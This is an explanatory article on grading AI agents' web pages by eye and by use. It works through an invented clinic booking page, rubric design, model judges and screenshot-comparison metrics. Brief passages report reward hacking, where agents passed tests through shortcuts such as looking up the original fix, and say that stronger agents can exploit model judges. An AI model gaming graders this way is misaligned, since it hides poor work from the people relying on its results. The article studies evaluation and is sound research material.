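# Grading AI Agents on Work Judged by Eye and by Use

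## Why some agent work cannot be graded by a test

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it, reading the error messages and revising. What it delivers at the end, such as a web page, a slide deck or a small game, is called the artifact. Developers mostly grade programming agents with programmatic checks, which are tests that a computer runs and marks as pass or fail. These checks work well for a sorting function, but a web page also has to look right, and people have to be able to find their way around it. Such requirements are called perceptual criteria, and an artifact meets them only if a person who sees or uses it judges that it does. Grading them draws on design practice, psychology and usability research as well as software testing.

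### The booking page

Take an invented case. A dental clinic gives an agent this brief:

> Build a page where patients can book an appointment. They choose a treatment, a dentist, a day and a time, enter a name and phone number, and send the request. Follow the attached picture of the desktop page. The page should look calm and trustworthy, and patients of any age should be able to use it on a phone without help.

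The agent delivers a page, and it passes all twelve checks that the clinic's developer runs (this number, like every figure about the clinic, is invented). The page loads without errors. The form rejects a phone number with letters in it. A script fills in every field, presses the submit button and finds the new appointment in the clinic's database. That is a sound way to test a booking. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a similar example: an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

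Then the receptionist opens the page and scrolls past the submit button twice, because it has pale grey lettering on white and sits below a long cancellation policy. On a phone, the calendar runs off the right edge of the screen, so the receptionist can't reach Thursday or Friday. Neither problem affected the script, because it located the button by its name in the code and ran in a desktop-sized window.

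A browser must render the code, turning it into an image or working page, before the receptionist can see or use it. The result depends on the screen width, the browser and the device's fonts. A screenshot records one rendering at one size and one moment, so a screenshot of the desktop page doesn't show the phone layout or anything that appears only after a click.

### Match, looks and use

Judging whether a page is good involves three questions: does it match a given design, does it look good, and can people use it? Each question needs its own method.

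Matching requires a reference image, a picture of how the artifact should look; the clinic's is attached to the brief. Vision2Web, the benchmark used in *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026), scores visual match separately from function. A model judge (an AI model that grades artifacts) splits the design and the screenshot into parts, such as the header and the main content, and scores each part between 0 and 1. The functional score is the percentage of expert-written test cases that pass.

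Visual design has no reference answer to test against. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) takes the position that aesthetic quality has no single objective truth. The study showed design professionals two pages at a time, hid which tool had made them, and asked, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" The benchmark covers only visual craft and excludes accessibility, loading time and code quality.

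The international standard definition of usability covers whether particular users reach their goals, how much effort that takes, and how satisfied they are.

The answers can easily differ for the booking page. Suppose the designer's picture has the pale button under the cancellation policy. If the agent copies it exactly, some patients never send the form. If the agent moves the button up and darkens it, the page matches the picture less closely, but more patients book. A version with default fonts and plain boxes might let every patient book in a minute but not strike anyone as calm or trustworthy.

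In *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took pages that eight AI tools had built from screenshots and opened them on nine combinations of device and browser. Of 203 pages, 68% broke on at least one combination, nearly always on a phone, compared with 40% of pages written by people. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, prompted directly, came closest to the original colours and second closest in the position of elements, yet all 43 of its pages broke somewhere. The commercial page builder v0 matched the originals slightly less well on both measures, but only 26% of its pages broke. A close match on a desktop was therefore a poor predictor of how a page would render on a phone. That finding is less likely to become outdated than the 68% figure, which may well be out of date already because newer models have replaced several of these tools.

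A page can also look good without working. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web apps from visual designs, found that 90.1% of the web deliveries it scored had at least one control that did not respond. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a game editor that an agent had built on its own. The opening screen met the engineer's expectations and the characters appeared, but nothing responded to the player's input, and the screen did not show where the fault was.

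People's opinions only partly separate how a product looks from how easy it is to use. In *Usable but Conventional* (Romero, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), 92 students rated ten interface prototypes on a scale from −3 to +3. One AI-made prototype got +1.5 for ease and −1.0 for inventiveness, and prototypes made by a human designer showed much the same pattern. But these were impressions from a questionnaire, and impressions of ease depend partly on looks. In *The influence of design aesthetics in usability testing* (Sonderegger and Sauer, 2010), 60 Swiss school pupils each used one of two simulated mobile phones, one attractive and one ugly, that worked identically. They had to send a text message and hide their own number when calling. Those with the attractive phone rated it as more usable and finished faster, although earlier experiments had found slower performance with the prettier product,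 or no difference. The effect on ratings recurs across studies but the effect on speed does not, which is a good reason to watch patients use the booking page as well as ask them about it.

### Three demands on a grader

The grader's weaknesses matter most when its scores are used in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. If the grader overlooks the phone layout, fixing it doesn't raise the reward, so training doesn't encourage the agent to fix it.

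The Qwen team, which builds the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, sets out three demands on a grader in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Scalability means that the grader can produce verdicts cheaply in the quantity that training needs. Faithfulness is the share of what the user really wants that the verdict reflects. Robustness means that the verdict stays faithful on unusual or hostile inputs, and also while an improving agent is optimising against it. The team argues that most existing graders meet only two of the three, and places the common ones like this:

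| Grader | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (small programmatic checks of the code) | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger agent can exploit them |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

Expert review is too slow to grade every output of a large training run. Suppose a run produces 800,000 booking pages, an invented but plausible number. At one minute per page, an expert would need more than 13,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. By contrast, Jung and colleagues collected 4,075 comparisons from a panel of 194 professionals.

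Unit tests cannot fully measure faithfulness because people rarely write down everything they want. The clinic never stated that patients must be able to find the submit button. That became a requirement when the receptionist scrolled past the button. More generally, the Qwen team argues that people often cannot spell out what they intend until a counterexample shows what they left out.

The table is only a rough guide, though. Expert review is faithful to the taste of experts, but Jung and colleagues caution that this only moderately matches the taste of ordinary users, and the clinic's patients are ordinary users. "Relatively" also overrates unit tests. On three programming benchmarks in the same Qwen paper, an average of 28.6% of one model's attempts passed the tests while using a shortcut that a monitor flagged, such as looking up the original fix. This is reward hacking, which means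 raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose, and no type of grader is immune to it. The three demands are more useful for assessing a particular grader than as a fixed ranking of types.

### What a program can still check

Anthropic advises developers to use deterministic graders where possible, model judges where necessary, and human reviewers judiciously for additional validation. Deterministic graders can handle a surprising amount of a visual task.

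Colour contrast is a calculation. Each colour has a relative luminance *L* between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the contrast ratio is

(*L* of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (*L* of the darker colour + 0.05).

White has *L* = 1 and the grey of the clinic's button has *L* ≈ 0.32, so their contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.37, or about 2.8. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the reference standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities, require at least 4.5 for normal-sized text. A program can determine in milliseconds that the button fails.

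Agents often leave out accessibility checks. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents build 90 websites. Eighty got a perfect score for function, but all 90 failed on contrast, with an average of about 63 offending elements per site. None of the agents had run a check specific to accessibility. The functional scores were trustworthy, since the automatic verdict agreed with that of human testers in 126 of 129 sampled test cases.

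A program can detect overflow from coordinates, because the browser keeps a tree of all the elements on a page with the position and size of each. If the calendar is 640 pixels wide and the phone's screen is 390, then 250 pixels of the calendar lie off the screen. Guo and colleagues built a detector that uses this information to compare a desktop rendering with another one. It flags content that runs off the screen, overlapping elements, stretched images and missing elements. On unseen pages it reached an F1 score of 0.903, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults found, and 1 is perfect. Each comparison took about an eighth of a second. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.851 when given the same page structure, and 0.779 when given the screenshots as well. The detector still made 19 mistakes on 408 pairs of renderings. Its false alarms were for shifts too small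 to matter to the human annotators, whose judgement had defined what counted as a fault.

Programs can detect other faults in similar ways. A program can request every link on the page and note which ones lead nowhere. It can also press each button and compare the page before and after. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark for mobile apps, found that the remaining failures are mostly buttons whose code never fires and targets that never appear on screen, and that both can be detected before the app runs. HTMLBench-400, a set of web tasks that *WebWorld* (2026) uses, has 6,000 browser tests made of actions such as clicking, typing and resizing the window. Of its five scoring dimensions, it leaves only visual design to a model judge.

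Some graders use a model for checks that a program would do better. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), a model judges phone screenshots against a list of criteria, including that touch targets measure at least 44 pixels. A program can measure that size exactly from the page, leaving the model to judge only the criteria that need interpretation.

*AccessGuru* (2025) notes that rule-based accessibility checkers catch faults of syntax and layout but miss faults of meaning. A checker can confirm that a photo of a clinic's entrance has a text description for blind visitors, but it cannot tell whether the text describes the entrance. A count of faults is also a poor measure of how much trouble people have. Huq and colleagues asked three blind testers to use several sites. The testers reported two, two and three problems on a travel site with 25 flagged elements, but ten, seven and five on a meal planner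 with only 15. Three testers are very few, but the gap between the two sites is wide.

In the clinic example, the developer darkens the lettering until the contrast ratio is 7 and lets the calendar shrink to the width of the screen, so both new checks pass. But the button is still below the cancellation policy, and no threshold can be used to determine whether a seventy-year-old patient will find it there or whether the page looks calm. Agents also have room to improve how their pages look. *AUV-Bench* (2026), which covers 1,395 web interfaces, found that even relatively strong models reach only moderate aesthetic quality on a professional rating scale.

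Grading this remainder takes several steps, which must be done in order. The grader first turns the brief into written criteria and has a program check every criterion it can decide. If a design exists, the grader then compares screenshots with it. To judge looks, the grader collects ratings from people and measures how far they agree, since a verdict that splits the raters evenly can't serve as a standard. To judge use, the grader watches patients try to book. A model judge has to reproduce these human verdicts, so the grader builds it after collecting them and then checks its scores against them. The scores can then go back to the agent as feedback on a draft or as a reward in training.

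## Turning a brief into criteria

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an artifact. The first step in writing one is to list everything the brief demands.

One sentence of a brief can hold several demands. The clinic wants patients of any age to use the page on a phone without help, which calls for readable text, a layout that fits the screen, treatment names without jargon and an obvious next step. Other demands follow from facts in the brief. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 yes-or-no criteria for a mortgage application page whose brief is only a few lines long. The brief gives a purchase price of $420,000 and a down payment of $84,000, so one criterion, which applies only if the page shows a loan amount, requires that amount to be $336,000. Twelve of the 18 criteria are critical, meaning a page that fails any of them does not do its job.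 These include the borrower's name but not the brand name.

A requirement becomes a gate, which a page either passes or fails, when nothing else can make up for missing it. OpenAI's *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (2026) uses a picture of a mobile checkout screen as an example. One gate requires every necessary component to be present, and the other requires the text to be legible and correctly spelled. Layout and realism are scored from 0 to 5, and each needs at least 3. The screen fails if it falls short on any of the four. OpenAI advises against averaging the results, which would let an attractive layout make up for a misspelled button. A model judge has to check these gates because the screen is only a picture. The clinic's page is made of code, so a program can check most of its gates.

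The remaining criteria should be narrow. *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild web pages from screen recordings, requires each item to cover a single visible attribute and not use "and". Its example of a bad item is "Is the button a red rounded rectangle with white text?", which it splits into four: whether there is a button, whether it is red, whether its corners are rounded and whether its text is white. If a button is red with white text but has square corners, two graders could reasonably disagree on the combined question, but not on the four separate ones.

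### The clinic's rubric

The clinic's rubric has ten criteria. The first four are gates for a program to check:

1. A script can book an appointment and find it in the database.
2. The page has every choice and field that the brief lists.
3. All normal-sized text has a contrast ratio of at least 4.5.
4. Nothing runs off a screen 390 pixels wide.

A page that fails a gate goes back to the agent without a score. Once a page passes every gate, people or a model judge score it from 0 to 5 on each of the other six criteria. The table shows scores for two invented pages, along with two possible sets of weights.

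| Criterion | Page A | Page B | Weights favouring ease | Weights favouring looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. How clearly does the submit button stand out on a phone? | 5 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| 6. How easily can a patient see which day and time are selected? | 5 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 7. How clear are the treatment names to someone with no dental knowledge? | 4 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| 8. How calm does the page look? | 2 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
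| 9. How trustworthy does the page look? | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10. How closely does the desktop page follow the designer's picture? | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Weighted average | | | A 3.9, B 3.6 | A 3.0, B 4.2 |

Each score level needs a description, or graders will give the same work different scores. For calmness, a 5 could mean the colours are muted and only one thing at a time draws the eye. A 3 could mean the page is mostly quiet but one element, such as a bright banner, competes for attention. A 0 could mean the patient doesn't know where to look first.

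The weighted average is the sum of each score times its weight, divided by 100. With the weights that favour ease, page A gets (5 × 30 + 5 × 20 + 4 × 15 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 10 + 2 × 10) / 100 = 3.9, and page B gets 3.6. With the weights that favour looks, the same pages get 3.0 and 4.2, so B wins.

Leaving the weights out amounts to weighting every criterion equally, which puts B ahead by 3.8 to 3.5. If weight is split equally within criteria 5 to 7 and within criteria 8 to 10, A wins only when ease of use carries more than about 58% of the total. The clinic should choose its weights before anyone sees the pages, because someone with a favourite could otherwise look for weights that make it win.

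A rubric can also weight some things more heavily than others without anyone noticing. Dai and colleagues score a page by the share of items it satisfies, so a part of the page with forty items counts forty times as much as a part with one. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores app screens that agents draw in the design program Figma. Of the 53 points in its rubric, 15 are for how the information is organised and only 8 are for user experience.

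How much a criterion affects a comparison depends on its weight and on how far apart the scores are. A criterion on which every page gets full marks has no effect, whatever its weight. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined a 100-point rubric for Korean essays, on which language models' essays averaged 18.35 points more than students' essays. Two of the 16 criteria, correct spelling and a suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of the gap. Every rater gave the models' essays full marks for spelling. Someone who saw only the totals could easily have thought the gap was mostly about content, so a grader should report each criterion's score as well as the total.

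### Yes-or-no items or scales

Yes-or-no items suit anything that is either present or absent. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on *WebDevJudge*, a benchmark of paired web pages. Judges that scored one page at a time agreed with people more often when using yes-or-no items than five-point scales. But the yes-or-no items were specific to each task, while the scales were the same for every task, so the higher agreement may be due to the task-specific wording rather than the number of score levels.

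A yes-or-no item can't record degrees of calmness. Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, used a model to score videos and presentations that agents had programmed, once on three-point scales and once on five-point scales. Three agents ranked in the same order both times, but the five-point scales produced about half as many ties. But more levels don't always help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that people and models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. These findings support yes-or-no gates and 0–5 scores for the clinic.

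### One rubric for every task or one for each

Huang and colleagues use the same 22 criteria for all 84 of their tasks. A general rubric saves work and makes scores comparable across tasks. It can also predict preferences fairly well. When professional designers chose between two agents' designs, the rubric's result matched their choice in 76.58% of comparisons. But a general rubric can't include criteria specific to one brief, such as one about a clinic's cancellation policy.

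Dai and colleagues have models write a separate rubric for every page, each with 32 to 248 items. To test whether this helps, they asked five interface experts on 50 tasks which of two generated pages better matched the original recording. Three model judges then assessed the pages with and without the rubric. The table shows how often, on average, the three judges agreed with the experts.

| What the judge could see | Without rubric | With rubric |
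|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video of the page | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

The 96% agreement in the paper's abstract (48 of 50 tasks) is the best single result, from one judge that had the rubric, the code and the video. Without the rubric, the judges also gave higher scores, which differed little between good and bad pages.

The gain is large, but the comparison is between a detailed rubric and no rubric, so it doesn't show that a rubric for each task beats a good general one. The task also suits long checklists, because the recording shows exactly what the page should contain. The clinic's brief is more open, so a mixture of general and task-specific criteria makes sense. Criteria 5, 6, 8 and 9 could apply to many booking pages, while criteria 7 and 10 depend on this clinic's treatments and its designer's picture.

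### Experts or models as authors

Li and colleagues estimate that writing a rubric for one task takes about 20 minutes, not counting research, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write most of theirs. The generated rubrics averaged about 30 items. Some were more detailed than the human-written ones when the request referred to real applications, but when the request was vaguer, some items were too specific or too broad.

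Model-written rubrics do worse than human-written ones on hard cases. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised the accuracy of the verdicts by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics tended to focus on surface features such as format and length, and neglected unstated requirements such as whether the task was feasible.

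*RubricBench* (2026) gives an example in which this reverses the verdict. A user asked for something that could not be done in full. One answer looked complete but was misleading, while the other admitted its limits and contained working code. The human-written rubric required an answer to admit that the full task was infeasible, so the honest answer won. The model-written rubric listed implementation details, such as the use of particular libraries, and the misleading answer won. A model writing criteria for the clinic could make the same kind of omission. It would probably include a calendar and a submit button. The receptionist would add that patients must be able to tell that their request has arrived, because otherwise they phone to ask.

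Gupta and Chandwani compared expert-written and model-written rubrics on the same 92 runs, in which agents turned Figma designs into working web pages. They measured agreement among three model judges using kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 with the expert-written rubrics and 0.46 with the model-written ones. But the experts wrote four rubrics and the model wrote eight, so the difference may not be due only to who wrote them.

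A sensible compromise is for a model to write the draft and experts to revise it. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, uses this procedure. Most of its rubrics have 15 to 40 items. The experts mark each item as essential, important or optional, and at least one other expert in the field reviews each rubric. People can also help at the start. The method that recovered the most human criteria in *RubricBench*'s tests began with general criteria that people had chosen, though it still recovered only 53.8%.

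### How much agreement a rubric adds

Li and colleagues also measured how a rubric affects human graders. They used a public collection of requests for web pages, each with two versions by different models and a user's vote. For 100 of these pairs, two annotators tried both pages and then named a winner or declared a tie. The annotators agreed with each other on 65.0% of the pairs and matched the original user's vote on only 53.0%.

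The researchers then wrote rubrics by hand for 50 pairs. Each rubric was a tree of yes-or-no items, with branches for the page's purpose, visible elements and behaviour. With these rubrics, the annotators agreed on 92.0% of the pairs. A third annotator judged the same pairs with model-written rubrics, and agreement was 90.0%.

These figures count ties. When ties are excluded, agreement was already 91.3% without a rubric and rose only to 95.5% with one, so the gap shrinks from 27 points to about four. It shrinks because the annotators seldom picked opposite winners. Without a rubric, they disagreed on 35 of 100 pairs. If the 91.3% covers the pairs for which both annotators named a winner, they picked opposite winners in at most six of those 35. In the other 29 or more, one annotator declared a tie and the other named a winner, so they mostly disagreed about whether a difference was large enough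 to matter.

The criteria can't account for all 27 points of the improvement. The guidelines that came with the rubrics probably explain part of it. Annotators had to state a preference whenever they saw an important difference, instead of defaulting to a tie. They also had to put working functions before looks, unless the request was mainly about design, and follow the rubric in difficult cases. A clinic could adopt rules like these without writing any criteria. The two rounds also covered different numbers of pairs, and the annotators were two of the paper's authors, who may have become more consistent with practice.

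### Does a rubric only narrow the question?

A rubric might produce agreement by replacing a hard question with an easy one. If the clinic's only criterion were whether the page has a submit button, graders would agree on every page, but nobody could tell from their verdicts which page patients prefer. The annotation study by Li and colleagues can't rule this out, because all the graders it compares used rubrics. A fair test needs verdicts from people who did not use the rubric.

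In the study by Dai and colleagues, experts chose the better match as a whole, and judges with the rubric agreed with them more often than judges without it. The rubric so helped the judges answer the experts' question, although that question was fairly narrow. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the designers did not see the automated scores, and their choices agreed less closely with those scores. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 3.5 percentage points higher than Qwen 3.8 Max on the rubric, yet the designers chose Qwen's designs slightly more often.

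Gupta and Chandwani's results strengthen the objection. With the expert-written rubrics, their model judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.60, but on individual runs their agreement with a human expert was only 0.08 for the finished page and 0.06 for how the agent worked. The model judges and the expert did find the same main gap between the stronger and weaker agents. There was only one expert, so the low figures may partly reflect that person's taste.

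A rubric can also leave out something important even when its criteria are sound. Rusia and colleagues gave 160 interface briefs to 15 leading models, and every model met more than 90% of the criteria. The best model met 99.2%, slightly above the 98.0% for human designers. But designs by different models for the same brief were much more alike than designs by a human and a model. Average originality, where a higher number means that two designs differ more, was 0.592 for pairs of models and 0.764 for pairs of a human and a model.

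The researchers measured originality in four steps:

1. A program divides each page into segments, such as a navigation bar or a table.
2. Two image models turn a picture of each segment into a list of numbers. The researchers trained a further step to ignore changes of wording, spacing or colour and to respond to changes of structure, such as missing or reordered parts.
3. An algorithm pairs up similar segments from the two pages and leaves the others unmatched. Larger segments, and those visible when the page opens, count for more. The result is a score for structural similarity.
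4. The similarity *S* of the two pages is 0.9 × structural similarity + 0.1 × colour similarity, and their distinctiveness is 1 − *S*. A model's originality is its average distinctiveness from models by other companies on the same briefs.

For example, two booking pages with a similarity of 0.4 would have a distinctiveness of 0.6, close to the average for two models.

The researchers checked the score against the choices of three reviewers, who saw two pairs of designs at a time and picked the pair whose designs were more alike. In the 80 cases with a clear choice, the score agreed with the reviewers 82.5% of the time. The reviewers agreed with one another 85.0% of the time. A model judge agreed with the reviewers more often, at 88.5%, but its scores were less dependable when the researchers changed a design step by step. In 18 such series, similarity should have moved steadily in one direction.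 It did in all 18 when measured by the score, and in 15 when measured by the model judge.

The gap between 0.592 and 0.764 does not show that people are more original than models in general. The human figure compares people's designs with models' designs, so it doesn't measure how alike two people's designs for the same brief would be. The human designers could adapt examples from public design libraries, and the models were not told to be original. The authors also work for Kombai, a company that sells AI design products. Still, the result shows that designs can get near-perfect rubric scores and still repeat one another a good deal.

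Adding originality to the rubric as a criterion could reward mistakes, because the distance score doesn't distinguish a page that is unlike the others because it is inventive from one that is unlike them because it is wrong. When the researchers later tested 18 more models, several met less than 90% of the criteria. The model with the highest originality, 0.810, met only 73.7%, the lowest share of all.

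Sameness also shows only when pages are compared, so a grader who sees one page at a time can't detect it. The clinic may not mind sameness, since patients may find a familiar layout easier to use. If the clinic wants to stand out, the grader needs to see other clinics' pages too.

The clinic can find other omissions by asking for an overall verdict alongside the rubric scores. OpenAI suggests asking people whether they would use a mockup to work on a real product and, if not, why. If the receptionist rejects a page that scored 4.5, the reason may belong in the rubric as an eleventh criterion.

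## Comparing a screenshot with a reference image

Criterion 10 of the clinic's rubric covers how closely the desktop page follows the designer's picture. A person can judge this by looking from one to the other. A program can also compare a screenshot of the page with this reference image, which developers call a screenshot diff. The comparison runs quickly and uses minimal computation, but its result means little unless the same page produces the same screenshot every time.

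### Making the rendering repeatable

Identical code can produce different pixels. Vitest's *Visual Regression Testing*, a guide to a testing tool for web code, names fonts as the main cause, because Windows, macOS and Linux all draw text differently. Graphics drivers, browser versions and running the browser without a visible window can also change the result. Playwright's *视觉比较*, a bilingual guide to screenshot tests in Microsoft's browser-automation tool, adds that rendering can depend on whether the computer runs on battery or mains power. Many of these differences appear at the edges of letters. A curve rarely follows the pixel grid, so the browser fills the edge pixels with intermediate shades, a technique called anti-aliasing. Two systems can produce slightly different shades.

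The page itself can also change between two screenshots on the same machine. The clinic's calendar opens on today's date, the free appointments vary, and a cursor blinks in the name field. The grader can remove these sources of variation as follows:

1. Run one version of one browser, with one set of fonts, in a container, which is a packaged software environment that can run on different computers.
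2. Set the window to 1280 by 800 pixels.
3. Fix the page's clock, for example at 10 a.m. on a chosen Monday. Playwright has a function for this.
4. Load the same invented appointments each time instead of the live ones.
5. Stop animations and hide the text cursor. The screenshot function in Playwright's *PageAssertions* does both by default. It skips to the end of animations that finish and resets endless ones to their starting state.
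6. Mask any region that still varies, such as an embedded street map. Playwright covers it with a pink box.
7. Wait for the fonts to load, then keep taking screenshots until two in a row are identical.

Masking a map with a pink box means the grader won't notice if the map is broken. The designer's picture has no pink box, so the grader must paint one in the same place. To measure the remaining noise, the grader can render one page twenty times and count the pixels that differ between renders. If the limit on differing pixels were below that count, good pages would fail at random.

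*Reftests*, from web-platform-tests, describes how browser makers avoid part of the problem in their shared test suite. The reference is usually a second web page, and the same browser renders both pages. Differences between machines then affect both images alike, so by default the test can require identical pixels. The clinic can't do this because its reference is a picture.

### Counting the pixels that differ

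The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, one of the scores in *Figma2Code* (2026), a benchmark for turning designs into code. It subtracts the two values at each of the *N* pixel positions, ignores the sign and takes the average:

MAE = (1/*N*) × Σ |*I*ᵢ − *Î*ᵢ|

*Figma2Code* cites earlier work in which this error closely tracked people's preferences. But the average combines how many pixels are wrong with how wrong they are. Turning 1% of the pixels from white to black gives the same error as darkening the whole page by 1% of the brightness range, which nobody would notice.

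pixelmatch, the open-source program that Playwright uses for its comparisons, counts pixels instead. The two images must have the same dimensions. For each position, it converts both colours to YIQ, a colour system from television that separates brightness from hue, and calculates the distance between them. Brightness counts most, as the guide *Pixelmatch Algorithm* explains, because the eye is more sensitive to it. If the distance exceeds a tolerance, the program examines the eight neighbouring pixels for the gradual change in brightness that marks an anti-aliased edge. It ignores such edges by default and counts the remaining pixels as different.

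The tolerance runs from 0 (strict) to 1 (lax). The default is 0.1 in pixelmatch and 0.2 in Playwright. A tolerance of 0.2 allows greys to differ by about a fifth of the range from black to white. Suppose the approved booking page has dark grey lettering on a white button, with a contrast ratio of 7, and a revision makes the lettering 50 steps lighter on the scale from 0 to 255. At a tolerance of 0.2, the comparison counts no pixel as different, even though the contrast ratio has fallen to about 3.4. The clinic's contrast gate would catch this, because it calculates the ratio from the colours in the code.

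Another setting limits how many pixels may differ. Vitest has no default for this and uses 1% in its example. A 1280×800 screenshot has 1,024,000 pixels, so 1% allows 10,240 to change. A 120×40 submit button covers 4,800 pixels, or 0.47%, so the page could lose the button and still pass.

The same limit can reject a harmless change. Suppose the page has a coloured header across its full width, and the agent makes it 8 pixels taller. The extra strip covers 8 × 1280 = 10,240 pixels, exactly the number allowed. The taller header also moves the text below it, which changes more pixels and puts the page over the limit. The page fails, though hardly any patient would see a difference. On a page with no header and little text, the same shift might pass.

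Shifts like this are common because browsers position many elements relative to one another. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation*, call the problem visual repair coupling. In their example, a model corrected one fault in a grey bar but got the bar's length and the scale of the whole page wrong. A one-line edit can therefore produce a large pixel difference, and the size of the difference doesn't show whether the edit did harm.

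### Setting limits for each region

A missing button is easy to detect if the grader compares a smaller area. A crop of 160 by 80 pixels around the button contains 12,800 pixels, so losing the button changes 37.5% of them, which exceeds any sensible limit. The long cancellation policy needs more tolerance because small differences in fonts affect every line. For text-heavy areas, Vitest suggests letting 10% of the pixels differ.

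The way the grader crops the screenshot affects whether it detects that an element has moved. If it always crops the same coordinates, a button that has moved will fail the comparison. If it finds the button in the page and captures only that element, the crop moves with the button. The grader then doesn't penalize an 8-pixel shift, but it also doesn't penalize moving the button below the cancellation policy. A grader that captures elements should therefore check their coordinates separately.

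Newer versions of pixelmatch can find the worst region without a list of elements. They slide a square window over the image and return the largest number of differing pixels in any position. In a 40-by-40-pixel window, a missing solid-coloured button changes all 1,600 pixels, the extra strip of header changes 320 (20%), and noise spread evenly over 1% of the page changes about 16. A limit of 50% would catch the missing button and ignore the strip and the noise, although shifted text could come closer to the limit. The program pixeldelta groups the differing pixels into clusters and estimates how far each has moved, which helps a grader tell one shifted element from a change across the whole screen.

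### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. Suppose a window has mean brightness *m* in the reference and *m′* in the screenshot, with standard deviations *s* and *s′*, and the covariance *c* measures how far the two patterns of light and dark coincide. Then

SSIM = [(2*mm′* + *C*₁) × (2*c* + *C*₂)] / [(*m*² + *m′*² + *C*₁) × (*s*² + *s′*² + *C*₂)]

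The constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ prevent division by zero and are usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for brightness values from 0 to 255. The terms with *m* compare brightness, and the others compare contrast and structure. The score for the page is the average over all windows, and 1 means the images are identical. The measure is old, but *ComUICoder* (2026), a system that writes web code from designs, still reports it as a sign of consistent layout.

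Suppose a window over the button's lettering has mean 230 and standard deviation 50 in the reference. If the button is missing, the same window in the screenshot is pure white, so *m′* = 255 and both *s′* and *c* are 0. The brightness part is still 0.995, but the structure part is 58.5 / 2,558.5, or 0.023, so the window scores about 0.02. The missing button is easy to detect from this score, but averaging over all the windows hides it. If 0.47% of the windows score nearly 0 and the rest match, the page still scores about 0.995.

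Blank areas also inflate the score. Two white windows match perfectly, so if four-fifths of the reference image is white, an empty page scores about 0.8. A grader should calculate this baseline before treating 0.85 as a good result.

A small, even change in brightness barely affects SSIM. If a window's mean goes from 200 to 210 and its pattern stays the same, its score drops by about 0.001. A shift in position lowers the score much more, because letters that have moved 8 pixels no longer line up with the originals and the covariance falls. The usual form of SSIM doesn't measure hue, so replacing a blue button with an equally bright green one doesn't change the score.

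### Distances between neural features

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) describes SSIM as a simple, shallow function that misses much of human perception. The study collected people's judgements of which images looked more alike and found that features from neural networks matched them far better. The resulting measure is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, explains how to calculate it:

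1. Feed both images through a network that has learned to classify photographs.
2. Record the network's internal values, or activations, at several layers. For the network VGG16 there are five.
3. Multiply the activations by learned weights.
4. Calculate the difference between the two images' activations at each position, average it over the width and height, and add up the layers.

A result of 0 means no difference. Because the features cover areas larger than one pixel, LPIPS is less sensitive to a slight shift than a pixel count is. But it is based on human judgements of small patches of photographs, so its weights may not suit pages of text and boxes.

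*1D-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of interface code, bases its similarity score mainly on LPIPS, supplemented by SSIM and cues about text and layout. It averages the score only over pages that render, so it reports the share that render separately. On the similarity score alone, an agent with ten excellent pages and ninety that crash could beat one with a hundred good pages.

CLIP reduces a whole image to one list of numbers. The model learned from millions of images and their captions to give matching pictures and text similar lists. *UICopilot* (2025) measures the similarity of two screenshots by the cosine of the angle between their lists *a* and *b*:

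cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity score is the cosine between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. CLIP is trained to match images with captions. A caption such as "a booking page for a dental clinic" fits the page with or without its submit button, so this training does little to make the model represent the button. Low resolution is also a problem. A common version of CLIP takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and divides them into squares of 32 by 32. Resizing a 1280×800 screenshot to fit shrinks the button to about 21 by 11 pixels, less than a quarter of the area of one square.

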